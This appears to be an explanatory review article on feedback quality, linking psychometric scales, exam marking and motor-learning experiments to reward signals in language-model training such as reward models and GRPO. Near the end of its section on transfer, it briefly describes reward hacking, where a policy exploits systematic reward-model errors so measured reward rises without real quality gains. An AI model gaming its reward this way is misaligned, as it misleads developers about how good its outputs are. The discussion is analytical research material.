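# Accurate and discriminating feedback: what research on human learning suggests for AI training signals

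## What is the difference between accurate and discriminating feedback?

Feedback is information that a learner receives about the quality of a performance. It may be the mark on an essay, a coach's report of how far a throw missed, or the number that a program assigns to a language model's answer during training. Feedback is accurate if it never rates the worse of two performances higher. It is discriminating if it assigns different values to performances that differ in quality. If a teacher writes "pass" on both a mediocre essay and an excellent one, the marks are accurate but not discriminating, because the writers can't tell from them whose essay was better.

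Accuracy usually gets more attention than discrimination. In *Questionnaire discrimination*, Hankins (2007) pointed out that clinical researchers check a questionnaire for reliability (how little measurement error it has) and validity (whether it measures what it should), but neither check shows how well the scores distinguish between people. Hankins analysed a twelve-question mental health survey answered by 14,761 people in Britain. Reliability was nearly the same whether each answer was scored as 0 or 1 (0.89) or from 0 to 3 (0.88). But under the 0-or-1 scoring, 54.2% of the people got the lowest possible total, so their scores could not distinguish them from one another.

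### Five essays, marked three ways

Suppose we know the true quality of five essays, and three examiners mark them. The first gives only pass or fail, with the pass mark at 60, and never makes a mistake. The second marks from 0 to 100 and never makes a mistake either. The third also marks from 0 to 100, but some marks are too high and others too low, by as much as 13 points.

| Essay | True quality | Pass or fail | 0–100, no error | 0–100, with noise |
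|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | pass | 85 | 78 |
| B | 70 | pass | 70 | 81 |
| C | 70 | pass | 70 | 57 |
| D | 55 | fail | 55 | 60 |
| E | 30 | fail | 30 | 33 |

Five essays make ten pairs. In nine of them one essay is better; B and C are equally good.

| Marking | Unequal pairs in the right order | Unequal pairs that tie | Unequal pairs in the wrong order | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 6 | 3 (A–B, A–C, D–E) | 0 | tie |
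| 0–100, no error | 9 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 0–100, with noise | 7 | 0 | 2 (A–B, C–D) | 24 points apart |

The pass-or-fail marks are accurate, since they put no pair in the wrong order, but they don't show three real differences. The noisy marks put one more pair in the right order but are inaccurate because they put others in the wrong order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They count a pair as correct only when the scores have the same relation (higher, lower or equal) as the true qualities, so a tie between unequal performances is an error. By their count, the pass-or-fail marks and the noisy marks do equally well, with seven pairs right out of ten. The looser definition distinguishes ties from wrong orders, which matters to a learner because a wrong order gives false information, while a tie only leaves information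 out.

Pass or fail is coarse feedback because it has few possible values. A mark from 0 to 100 is graded feedback, with 101 ordered levels. The number of levels limits how much feedback can discriminate, but where the levels fall also matters. If *k* essays out of *n* clear the pass mark, pass or fail separates *k* × (*n* − *k*) pairs. For the five essays here, that is 3 × 2 = 6, the most pairs any two-level mark can separate. With a pass mark of 80, only A passes, and four pairs are separated. With a pass mark of 20, all five essays pass, and the marks are all correct but separate no pairs.

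Besides producing ties, accurate feedback can discriminate badly by placing scores too close together. A timid examiner might know the true qualities but shrink every distance from 70 to a hundredth of its size, giving marks of 70.15, 70.00, 70.00, 69.85 and 69.60. The order is still perfect, but the separation, or how far apart the scores lie, has almost vanished. A reader could calculate the original distances, so in principle no information is lost. In practice a good deal can be lost, because rounding to whole numbers turns all five marks into 70, and an error of half a point could scramble most of the order. Whether a gap is "tiny" therefore depends on the noise around it and on how strongly the learner responds to it.

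More separation is not always better. B and C are equally good, but the noisy examiner puts them 24 points apart. Specificity is the tendency to give equally good performances the same score. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that programs that score language models' answers often lack it. One of their examples is a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah shared the men's doubles title, so both names are correct. One widely used scoring program gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

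Counting the differences between scores would miss this problem. In *Discrimination and reliability*, Hankins (2008) defines two people as discriminated if their scores differ. By that definition, the noisy examiner discriminates all ten pairs, including the pair that should tie, while the flawless examiner discriminates only nine. Hankins had warned in the earlier article that a high count shows that the scores detect something, but not necessarily what the questionnaire was meant to measure.

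### Fineness, direction and explanation

Experiments on human learners often change several features of feedback at once. In 1932 Trowbridge and Cason asked blindfolded people to draw a three-inch line. According to Hanover College's course notes, *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results*, some participants heard only whether the line was correct, while others heard the size of the error in eighths of an inch and its direction. (Psychologists call information about the outcome of a movement "knowledge of results".) If the second group drew better lines, the cause could be the finer scale or knowing whether to draw longer or shorter next time.

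Feedback can be fine-grained without giving a direction, as in "three eighths of an inch off", or give a direction with little precision, as in "too long". *Decomposition of a sensory prediction error signal for visuomotor adaptation* addresses this distinction in how the brain corrects movements. The errors that people sense usually have both a size and a direction, and it was unclear whether the brain needs both to adapt.

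Explanation is a separate property of feedback. In *Focus on Formative Feedback*, a review of research on feedback in education, Shute (2008) distinguishes verification, which judges whether an answer is correct, from elaboration, which gives the learner cues toward a correct answer. Elaboration may address the particular error, offer a hint or work through an example. For essay D, the mark 55 is a fine-grained judgement, while "the third paragraph contradicts the first" is an explanation, which a score can't convey however fine the scale. So when students who read explanations outperform students who see only "right" or "wrong", the result is little evidence about whether a score with more levels would have helped them. The terms can also cause confusion, because Shute and other education researchers use "specificity" for the amount of detail in a message, which is unrelated to whether equal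 performances get equal scores.

### How a language model learns from scores

For each prompt, a language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs and draws its answer from that distribution. Researchers call the distribution a policy, and training changes it so that outputs with higher scores become more probable. For a mathematics problem, the score can come from a program that checks the final answer, and such programs typically give only pass or fail.

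Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers collect preference labels, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, to predict the choices. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes the standard way to do this. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the rewards of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a judge prefers A:

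P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and to 95% if A leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which raises the reward of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change any prediction.

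Under the formula, a one-point lead in reward for A predicts that 73% of judgements would favour it. This differs somewhat from a gap between two essay marks, because it reflects how often judges would prefer A rather than how much better A is. A large improvement that a quarter of judges overlook would earn about the same lead as a slight one that three quarters notice.

With a source of scores in place, training usually proceeds by a policy-gradient method. The policy writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the answer gets a score, and the method changes the policy's internal parameters in proportion to

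advantage × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of that answer under the policy, and the term with ∇ is the direction of change that makes the answer more probable. The advantage measures how much better the answer was than a baseline, such as the average score. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero causes no change. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

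Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, takes its baseline from the policy's other attempts. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the five essays were five answers that a model had written to one prompt, with pass as 1 and fail as 0, the advantages would be these:

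| Essay | True quality | Pass or fail | 0–100, no error | 0–100, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | +0.82 | +1.24 | +0.94 |
| B | 70 | +0.82 | +0.43 | +1.11 |
| C | 70 | +0.82 | +0.43 | −0.28 |
| D | 55 | −1.22 | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| E | 30 | −1.22 | −1.72 | −1.67 |

With pass/fail marks, training reinforces the excellent essay only as much as the two decent ones, and it discourages the near miss as strongly as the worst essay. With the noisy marks, training reinforces one of B and C and discourages the other, although they are equally good. If the pass mark drops to 20, every essay passes, so every reward equals the average, all five advantages are zero, and the group contributes nothing to the policy update.

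The timid examiner's marks fall between 69.60 and 70.15, but dividing by the standard deviation exactly undoes the shrinking, so they produce the same advantages as the full scale. The division cannot separate tied marks, and it would enlarge any noise in the marks along with the real differences. Lambert also describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out, and there the timid examiner's marks would produce advantages a hundredth of the size. Separation also affects how strongly plain policy-gradient training updates the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that too little reward variance (the spread of rewards over the outputs a policy is likely to produce) makes learning slow.

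Some developers now design rewards to meet these requirements. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a GRPO reward based on a judge model's check of an answer against a list of criteria, one at a time. The design principles include varying the reward whenever answers differ in quality, giving higher rewards for better performance on the criteria, and keeping partial credit instead of reducing it to pass or fail.

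A reward of this kind is still a single number. It can be fine or coarse, but it doesn't show which way an answer is wrong, as the comment "too long" would, or explain why. The policy learns which way to change by trying several answers and comparing their scores, which a student who writes one essay and sees "55" cannot do.

### Which human findings could carry over

People and language models both change in response to a feedback signal, but not always for the same reasons. A finding about people may transfer to language models if it is caused by the information in the signal, or by how a learner increases its reward by trying things and keeping what scores well. Transfer is doubtful if the cause is emotion, effort, attention or memory.

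The tie between A and B passes this test because no learner of any kind can work out from two identical marks which essay was better. Several of the mechanisms Shute lists fail it. Feedback can reveal a gap between a student's work and a goal, and closing that gap can motivate effort. Feedback can also relieve uncertainty, which people find unpleasant. Learners may ignore a comment that is too long. These effects do not follow from the information alone, and a policy that updates by the formula above has no obvious counterpart to them.

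Motor-skill research offers harder cases. *Knowledge of Results Precision and Learning* (Sousa Mendes and Bandeira Godinho, 1994) reviews studies that gave learners more or less precise reports of their errors, and adopts a list of three functions of feedback. Guidance steers the next attempt and is a good candidate for transfer to AI training. Motivation keeps the learner interested and is a doubtful candidate. Association, in which the learner gradually builds a general rule linking movements to their results, looks partly like statistical inference and partly like human memory, so the test does not settle whether it transfers. The review also reports that in some studies more precise feedback did not help children, or even made them worse, and suggests that they could not process the numbers in the time between attempts. If that is right, there is little reason to expect the same harm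 in a policy, which can process a score of 69.85 as easily as a score of 70.

Passing the test shows only that a finding is worth checking on models, because even a purely informational cause can affect another learner differently. Noise, for example, may lead a student with one badly marked essay to draw the wrong lesson from it. A policy trains on a great many scored answers, so random errors partly cancel out, but repeated errors do not. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the unwarranted score differences in reward models are largely repeated errors, which a policy can learn to exploit. The result is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

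## How much does a finer marking scale reveal about a student?

Test designers need to know how well each question, or item, separates strong students from weak ones. They call this the item's discrimination. Newsom's (2025) lecture slides on psychological measurement give a rough measure, the discrimination index, which is the pass rate among students with high total scores minus the pass rate among students with low total scores. If 90% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers pass an item, its discrimination index is 0.5.

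Designers also use the correlation between the item score and the total score, which is high when students who pass the item tend to do well on the whole test. If everyone passes, the index is zero and the correlation is undefined, because the item score doesn't vary. Both measures depend on who takes the test. A question about fractions might discriminate well among ten-year-olds and not at all among engineers.

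### From slope to information

Item response theory gets around this by modelling how likely each student is to pass each item. In its two-parameter logistic model, the probability of a pass is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here θ is the student's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is its discrimination. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry formula for preferences, but it compares a student with an item instead of one answer with another. A student whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, and *a* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. With *a* = 1, a student one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time and a student one unit below it 27%. With *a* = 2, the figures are 88% and 12%, so a single pass or fail is better evidence of which of the two students took the item.

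The textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* defines information as 1 divided by the variance of the ability estimate. The more information a test yields, the closer together the estimates would fall if a student could take it repeatedly without remembering it. For a single item, a course handout by Newsom (2025) gives the information as the squared slope of the curve divided by P(1 − P), the variance of the pass-or-fail result. The slope of the logistic curve at any point is *a*P(1 − P), so the formula simplifies:

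information = [*a*P(1 − P)]² / P(1 − P) = *a*²P(1 − P)

| Slope *a* | Chance of passing, P | Information from one item | Items needed for a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | about 21 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 101 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |

The last column relies on information adding up across items. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a total of 1 gives a standard error of one unit of ability. In the textbook's worked example, a student gets two of three items right, and the estimated ability is about 0.32. But the three items provide a total of only 0.66 units of information, so the standard error is 1.23, and the student could easily be well above or well below average.

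An item that nearly everyone passes yields almost no information, because P(1 − P) approaches zero as P approaches 1. The pass mark of 20, which all five essays cleared, is an example. Partchev (2004) explains in *A visual guide to item response theory* that an item yields the most information about students whose ability matches its difficulty, so an item that is trivial for one class may suit a weaker one. If a student passes every item on a test, the model's best estimate of that student's ability is infinite, because no failure sets an upper limit.

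P(1 − P) is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward when a policy passes a prompt with probability P. The reward therefore varies little on a prompt that the policy nearly always passes, just as an easy question gives little information about a student.

### When partial credit helps

Partchev gives the example of a question that asks for the area of a circle with a radius of 3 cm and offers three answers: 9.00, 18.85 and 28.27 square centimetres. The correct answer is 28.27. The answer 18.85 comes from confusing the area with the circumference, a mistake that takes some knowledge of circles. In Partchev's illustration, students of middling ability are most likely to choose 18.85 and the weakest are most likely to choose 9.00. Right-or-wrong marking scores both answers as zero.

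Samejima's graded response model, published in 1969, extends the two-parameter model to items with several ordered scores. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) describes it as a set of pass-or-fail splits of the same scale. The chance of scoring at least *k* is

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b_k))

and the chance of scoring exactly *k* is the chance of at least *k* minus the chance of at least *k* + 1. Each threshold b_k is the ability at which a student has an even chance of reaching that score. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) used the model for three pairs of test questions, each pair combined into one item worth 0, 1 or 2. Each combined item had two thresholds, one for scoring at least 1 and another for scoring 2.

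Suppose an item has a slope of 2 and ability thresholds of −1 for half credit and +1 for full credit. One examiner awards half credit, and another passes only complete answers. We calculate the information from the graded marks by squaring the rate at which each possible score's probability changes with ability, dividing by that probability, and adding the results for all the scores.

| Student's ability | Complete answers only | With half credit |
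|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.07 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| +1 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| +2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The extra level raises the information about the weakest student more than fourteenfold but adds almost nothing about the two strongest. An added level helps if its threshold lies near the ability of students whom the existing thresholds don't separate. To distinguish the strongest students, a teacher would need a level above "complete", perhaps for an unusually elegant solution.

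As an examiner adds levels along the whole scale, the information from one item approaches a limit of *a*²/3, which is 1.33 for an item with slope *a* = 2. For a student whose ability is at the pass mark, pass or fail already yields 1.00, three quarters of that limit. Fine marking is mainly useful for students far from any single pass mark. It can't remove the day-to-day variation in how well a student answers the same question, which only more questions can average out.

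These calculations assume that the half-credit threshold separates students as sharply as the full-credit one. *Optimized questionnaire item selection for tracking the progression of motor symptoms* (2026), which uses the model for Parkinson's disease, states the same assumption, that all the thresholds of an item share one slope. If examiners can't agree on what deserves half credit, the gain will be smaller than calculated.

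### The cost of cutting a score in two

Information can also be lost after marking, when a school converts a full range of marks to pass or fail. Suppose the marks follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the school passes everyone above the median. The correlation between the original marks and the pass-or-fail result is √(2/π), or about 0.80. If the marks have a straight-line relationship with another measure, such as later exam results, replacing them with pass or fail reduces the correlation with that measure to about 80% of its size. A correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.40, and the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation, falls from 25% to 16%.

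A single cut loses the least information at the median. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* cites the statistician Jacob Cohen's demonstration that the loss grows as the cut moves away from the mean. If only the top 10% of students pass, the mark's correlation with another measure falls to about 58% of its original size, and the variance it explains falls to about 34%.

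Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, cite simulations in which splitting scores in two reduced their reliability from 0.80 to 0.50. A direct calculation gives about the same result. If true differences between people account for 80% of the variance in the original scores, they account for 51% (64% of 80%) after a median split.

In Hankins's mental health survey, by contrast, scoring each answer as 0 or 1 barely changed the reliability. The survey added up twelve answers, so a person could still get any of thirteen totals, and random errors in the answers partly cancelled out. Many coarse verdicts can add up to a fine score if they vary, but more than half the people in that survey scored zero on all twelve answers.

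### How many levels are enough?

A scale with more levels captures more real variation, but people who can't tell neighbouring levels apart will choose between them partly at random. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises an influential review by Cox, who described this as a trade-off between signal and noise. Cox judged that scales with two or three options convey too little information and that having more than nine adds little benefit.

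Researchers have tested this mostly with questionnaires. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant on eleven scales, ranging from 2 to 101 points. Most repeated the ratings one to three weeks later, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings measured reliability. Yang and colleagues instead measured it by comparing the spread of people's estimated scores with the error in those estimates. They simulated responses and also had 3,434 Taiwanese school students rate their interest in various kinds of work. The table shows selected results. Those from Yang and colleagues are for the simulated 11-item test with 200 people and the students' ratings of practical, "realistic" work.

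| Points on the scale | Preston and Colman, repeated ratings | Yang and colleagues, simulation | Yang and colleagues, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.810 | – |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.840 | 0.626 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.848 | 0.729 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.851 | 0.765 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.853 | 0.776 |
| 101 | 0.90 | – | 0.835 |
| Continuous | – | 0.856 | 0.841 |

The gains slow down at around seven points in all three columns. For the students, Yang and colleagues estimated the bend in the curve at 7.6 options. Much of the levelling off comes from arithmetic, so it would also apply to a program that scores a model's answers. It is commonly explained by people's inability to keep more than about seven categories apart, but the curve also flattened for simulated respondents, which had no such limit. A finer scale adds even less on longer tests. In a simulated test of 61 items, going from three points to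 a continuous scale raised reliability only from 0.967 to 0.977.

The studies disagree about very fine scales. Reliability fell slightly at 101 points for Preston and Colman, whereas Yang and colleagues' students did best on the 101-point and continuous scales. Their different measures may partly explain this, since a person can answer consistently within one session but differently two weeks later. High reliability can also mislead, because consistent answers may reflect a habit rather than an opinion. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* points out that people have habits in using a scale, such as favouring its ends, which can inflate reliability.

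Extra levels sometimes add nothing. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire among adults* found that people couldn't reliably distinguish the low and middle categories of a seven-point scale. On one half of the questionnaire, the estimated thresholds between categories were out of order. The researchers recommended using five or six points instead.

### When markers disagree

A second examiner can check an exam mark, unlike a questionnaire answer, which is a self-report. Bramley (2009), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, compared the marks of examiners and their team leaders in 38 public exams. For the typical one-mark question, examiners and team leaders agreed on about 99% of scripts. Agreement fell as the maximum mark rose. It was also lower where the mark scheme left room for interpretation, by about 3 percentage points on one-mark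 questions and about 10 on questions worth five to nine marks.

Some of that fall is inevitable, because a longer scale gives markers more ways to differ by a single mark. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, reports that in international studies of six-mark questions, markers agreed exactly 46% to 75% of the time and came within one mark 87% to 98% of the time. The scale was too fine for markers to agree exactly every time, but the marks still carried a good deal of information.

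Rhead and colleagues also examined how marking errors affect final grades. Exam boards had mixed scripts already marked by senior examiners into other examiners' work without telling them which ones. The chance that a candidate would get the grade the senior examiners' marks would have given ranged from 96% in a mathematics qualification to 52% in an English language and literature qualification. In every subject, the chance of being within one grade of it was above 95%.

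These figures depend on the width of the grades as well as the quality of the marking. Suppose marking errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 marks. A script in the middle of a ten-mark grade then gets the right grade about 90% of the time. If the board halves the width to five marks, this drops to 60%. The narrower grades are still more informative, because anyone can merge them back into the wide ones, which hide some real differences between scripts along with some marking errors.

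Still, marks can be finer than is useful. With the same errors, rounding every mark to the nearest ten would nearly double the error variance, from 9 to about 17. Rounding to the nearest three would raise it only to about 9.8, and rounding to whole marks would make almost no difference. Marks in tenths would look more precise but add little information. If two essays truly differ by two marks, the better one would get the higher mark only about 68% of the time, given independent errors of this size.

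Redesigning the scale may do little to reduce such errors. Pinot de Moira (2019), in *Features of a levels-based mark scheme and their effect on marking reliability*, modelled the double marking of 133 long-answer questions and found that the design of the mark scheme explained very little of the disagreement. Most of it came from the individual answers, and better answers were harder to mark consistently. Pinot de Moira recommended basing the number of marks in each level on how finely examiners can discriminate. Some assessors avoid the scale and compare essays in pairs. Adding up marks from more questions also helps, because independent errors partly cancel. For the physics exams that Rhead and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of the marking error was typically within 4% of the maximum mark on a single paper and within 2% on a whole qualification.

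### Precision and learning

All of this concerns what an examiner can learn from a score. Item response theory treats a student's ability as fixed during a test, and *The Basics of Item Response Theory* notes that teaching between two tests would change it. The rating and marking studies measured consistency, and none tested whether students who received finer scores went on to do better work.

The questions that measure ability most precisely may not be the ones that help students learn most. A question that 95% of a class passes yields little information about most students' ability, but a student who fails it may discover exactly which rule to revise. A finer mark may also affect the student's motivation. To find out whether finer feedback improves learning, researchers have to give it to some learners and not to others, and then test both groups without it.

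## Do people learn a movement better when told the size of their error?

Psychologists who study movement have given some learners more precise feedback than others since at least 1932, though most of the early experimenters left out the later test without feedback. Trowbridge and Cason, whose line-drawing experiment began this research, were testing Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", the theory that satisfaction strengthens the act before it and discomfort weakens it. *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (Postman, 1947) explains that Thorndike assumed the words "right" and "wrong" satisfied or annoyed people. Edward Tolman and others replied that the words might simply tell people which response was correct. The exact size of a miss should add little if "right" works mainly by pleasing the learner, but it could help a good deal if "right" works by informing them.

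Sixty adults drew the three-inch lines. After each line, some heard "right" or "wrong", some heard the size of their error in eighths of an inch and its direction, some heard a nonsense syllable, and some heard nothing. The people who heard the size and direction drew the most accurate lines. The nonsense syllables tested whether any sound after a line would help. Postman reports that other experimenters used uninformative signals for the same purpose, but that Thorndike's group objected that people might take a neutral signal as approval.

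Trowbridge and Cason measured accuracy only during practice, while people were still getting feedback. Someone who hears "three eighths too long" can shorten the next line without having learned what three inches feels like. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that methods that improve performance in training may not improve it later, and that methods that make training harder sometimes produce more durable skill. A retention test, given later without feedback, can show whether people learned the length or only used the feedback to correct their next attempt.

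### Size and direction

The feedback in that experiment gave both the size and direction of each error, but a simple calculation shows how much each could contribute. Suppose a person's lines are always off by the same whole number of eighths, from eight too short to eight too long, which leaves 17 possibilities. Suppose also that the person can adjust by exact eighths and remembers every result.

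| Feedback after each line | Most attempts needed to draw a correct line |
|---|---|
| "Right" or "wrong" | 17 |
| Direction only | 5 |
| Size only | 3 |
| Size and direction | 2 |

Telling someone that a movement was "wrong" rules out one possible length, while "too long" rules out about half of them. "Five eighths off" leaves only two. If the person then corrects in the wrong direction, the next error will be twice as large, which shows that the other direction was right. The size of the error is therefore more useful here than its direction.

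The lines real people draw vary even when they aim for the same length, so one miss is a poor guide to the next, and knowing its size helps less. *Influence of three accuracy levels of knowledge of results* describes an experiment in which 180 people learned to throw at a target. Some were told only whether they had hit it, some were also told the direction of their misses, and some were told both the direction and the size. Their success rates rose by 15.56%, 14.16% and 14.45% respectively, so neither addition gave a clear advantage during practice. This may be because the throws varied too much for the last miss to be much help in planning the next throw.

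### Gains that appear after practice

Sousa Mendes and Bandeira Godinho counted the effects of more precise feedback across the studies they reviewed. These are the results for adults. A transfer test asks the learner to perform a changed version of the task.

| Effect of more precise feedback | During practice | Retention test | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| No difference | 8 | 7 | 3 |
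| Worse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best at a middle level of precision | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In this count, precise feedback does better during practice, but the result is much less clear afterwards. The count also gives an experiment with 19 people the same weight as one with 200, and "no difference" may only mean that an experiment was too small to detect one. Two of the 16 favourable results come from knob-turning experiments, published in 1953 and 1955, that compared true scores with erroneous ones and so tested accuracy rather than precision.

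In three of the five experiments where precise feedback improved retention, it made no difference during practice, so measuring only practice would have missed the benefit. *Precision of Knowledge of Results* (Reeve, Dornier and Weeks, 1990) reports one of these experiments and examines how the value of precise feedback depends on the accuracy a task requires. If any stop within an inch of a mark counts as success, for example, reporting errors in hundredths of an inch is unlikely to help much. In the experiment, 48 adults practised a positioning and timing task 31 times, then did it ten times without feedback. Magill and Wood (1986) found the same pattern with 19 adults, who practised a timing task 100 times, then did it 20 times without feedback.

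A modern line-drawing study, *Changing the type of knowledge of results affects the learning* (2021), included the tests that Trowbridge and Cason left out in 1932. Researchers at Central Michigan University divided 48 people into groups that got no feedback, vague feedback, precise feedback or visual feedback, and tested everyone the next day. The significant difference they reported between groups was that people who got visual feedback did better than people who got none. That doesn't establish that precise words teach more than vague ones, which was the comparison that interested Trowbridge and Cason.

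The result isn't strong evidence that the two kinds of feedback teach the same amount, either. If the groups were the same size, each had 12 people. With groups of 12, an ordinary comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from more precise feedback.

### Learning from hits and misses

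Many recent experiments compare showing people their error with telling them only whether they hit or missed. A person reaches for a target with their hand hidden, while a computer secretly changes which movements will hit it. Some people see a cursor that shows where their reach ended relative to the target, while others see or hear only whether they succeeded.

Signals of success and failure carry no direction, so they don't show the learner what to change, as Kuling, de Brouwer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Correcting for natural visuo-proprioceptive matching errors based on reward*. The learner has to vary the movement and notice which versions succeed. According to Postman, Thorndike similarly came to believe that punishment, such as the word "wrong", does little to weaken an act directly but can make behaviour more variable, which gives the correct act more chances to occur and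 earn a reward.

This kind of search works only if some attempts succeed. Suppose a person's reaches scatter around the intended direction with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and a reach counts as a hit if it lands within 2 degrees of the rewarded direction.

| How far the rewarded direction has moved from the person's aim | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 0° | 38% |
| 1.5° | 36% |
| 7.5° | 8% |
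| 25° | almost zero |

When the target zone moves by 1.5 degrees, the person still hits it often, and most of the hits fall on the side toward which the zone moved, so the person can follow it by repeating what worked. After a sudden move of 25 degrees there are no hits to repeat, just as GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt on which every answer fails. Consistent with this, *Implicit reward-based motor learning* (van Mastrigt, Tsay and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in many studies learned from hits and misses when the rewarded direction moved gradually, but that large or abrupt changes were hard to learn. Seeing the error helps even after a large change, because a 25-degree miss still shows which way to correct and by how much.

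Nardi, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating error-based and reward-based learning in a real-world task via gradual perturbations*, compared the two kinds of feedback in a game of pool. Their 32 players hit real balls while wearing virtual-reality headsets that gradually rotated the cue ball's apparent path. In one session, players saw the cue ball's path up to the collision but not whether the target ball went in. In the other, they saw a prepared recording of a successful shot if they succeeded and no ball movement if they failed. By the end of practice, they had corrected for the rotation about equally well in both sessions. But after a failed shot, they changed their aim more when they had seen only that it failed, as would be expected if they were searching.

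The equal result depends partly on how the researchers set up the game. They widened the range of angles that counted as success, because learning from success alone would otherwise have been too hard, and they introduced the rotation in small steps, which kept success possible.

The search makes people's reaches less consistent. In *Reach adaption to a visuomotor gain with terminal error feedback*, Ikegami, Flanagan and Wolpert (2022) gradually magnified the movement of a cursor relative to the hand until people had to shorten a 10 cm reach to 7.5 cm. All three groups learned to do so, but some were less consistent than others. The last column gives the share of misses among a sample of reaches made after the change was complete.

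| What people could see | Spread of reach lengths | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The cursor throughout the reach | 0.40 cm | 6% |
| The cursor at the end of the reach | 0.60 cm | 20% |
| Only whether the reach was a hit | 0.95 cm | 45% |

Exploration probably explains only part of the wider spread. People who were told only whether they hit the target got the same signal for a reach through its centre as for one that just caught its edge, so they couldn't tell that the first was better.

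Yet the people who saw most did worst when the cursor disappeared. Ikegami and colleagues next switched both groups that had seen the cursor to hit-or-miss feedback. Within 30 reaches, six of the nine people who had watched the cursor throughout were missing on average, compared with two of the ten who had seen it only at the end. A person who watches the cursor can correct a reach while making it, and so has less need to plan it well. The cause may therefore be when people saw their errors, since both groups had seen the size and direction. (How often feedback comes, and whether it comes after small errors at all, are separate questions again.)

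Several other studies that van Mastrigt and colleagues cite found that learning from success lasted longer than learning from visible error. Kuling and colleagues found no such difference. They studied a mistake people make naturally when they can't see their hand, which is to misplace it by about 4 cm. Twelve people learned to correct this once by watching a cursor and once with a target that turned green when the hand was in it. Their accuracy was similar immediately after both kinds of training. Over the next 60 reaches without feedback, they drifted all the way back to their original errors after both.

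People had up to ten seconds per attempt to move around until the target turned green, so a single attempt could give them many yes-or-no signals. The result therefore doesn't show that one such signal per attempt is as good as seeing the error.

### When a visible error leads people off target

Seeing an error can also change what people learn to do. Suppose an unseen force pushes a dart 10 mm to the right on seven throws out of ten and 10 mm to the left on the other three. A thrower who aims 10 mm to the left of the bullseye hits it 70% of the time but misses by 20 mm on the remaining throws. A thrower who aims 4 mm to the left always misses, by 6 mm or 14 mm, but has a smaller average squared error, 84 mm² against 120 mm². The best aim therefore depends on whether the goal is to hit the bullseye most often or to minimize the average squared error.

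Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, used this idea to find out which goal people pursue. On each reach, they shifted a hidden cursor sideways by an unpredictable amount. They chose the mix of small and large shifts so that aiming 5.4 mm to one side would minimise squared error, while aiming 10.7 mm to the side would produce the most hits. Ninety people made 500 reaches each. After a hit, those who received rewards saw the target double in size, heard a pleasant sound and earned two Canadian cents.

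People who got only the reward moved close to the aim that produced the most hits. The confidence interval for their average ran from 7.1 to 10.8 mm. People who saw only where the cursor ended up settled near the aim that minimised squared error. People who got both kinds of feedback did the same, even though they hit the target less often and earned less money as a result. Their aims were indistinguishable from those of people who got no reward. In another experiment, the researchers blurred or hid the cursor midway through the reach, expecting people to rely more on the reward when they could see less, but people did not rely on it more.

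If only hits count, misses of 6 mm and 14 mm are equally bad, and a measure of distance separates them anyway. The distances are true, but they measure something other than success. Any learner that minimises squared distance would end up at the same aim as these people, including a computer program. The human part of the result is that people gave the reward almost no weight once they could see the error. A programmer who combined two such signals could choose how much each one counted. (The reward here was all or nothing; some of the same researchers later varied how steeply a reward rises as a reach improves.)

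### Precision that learners can't use

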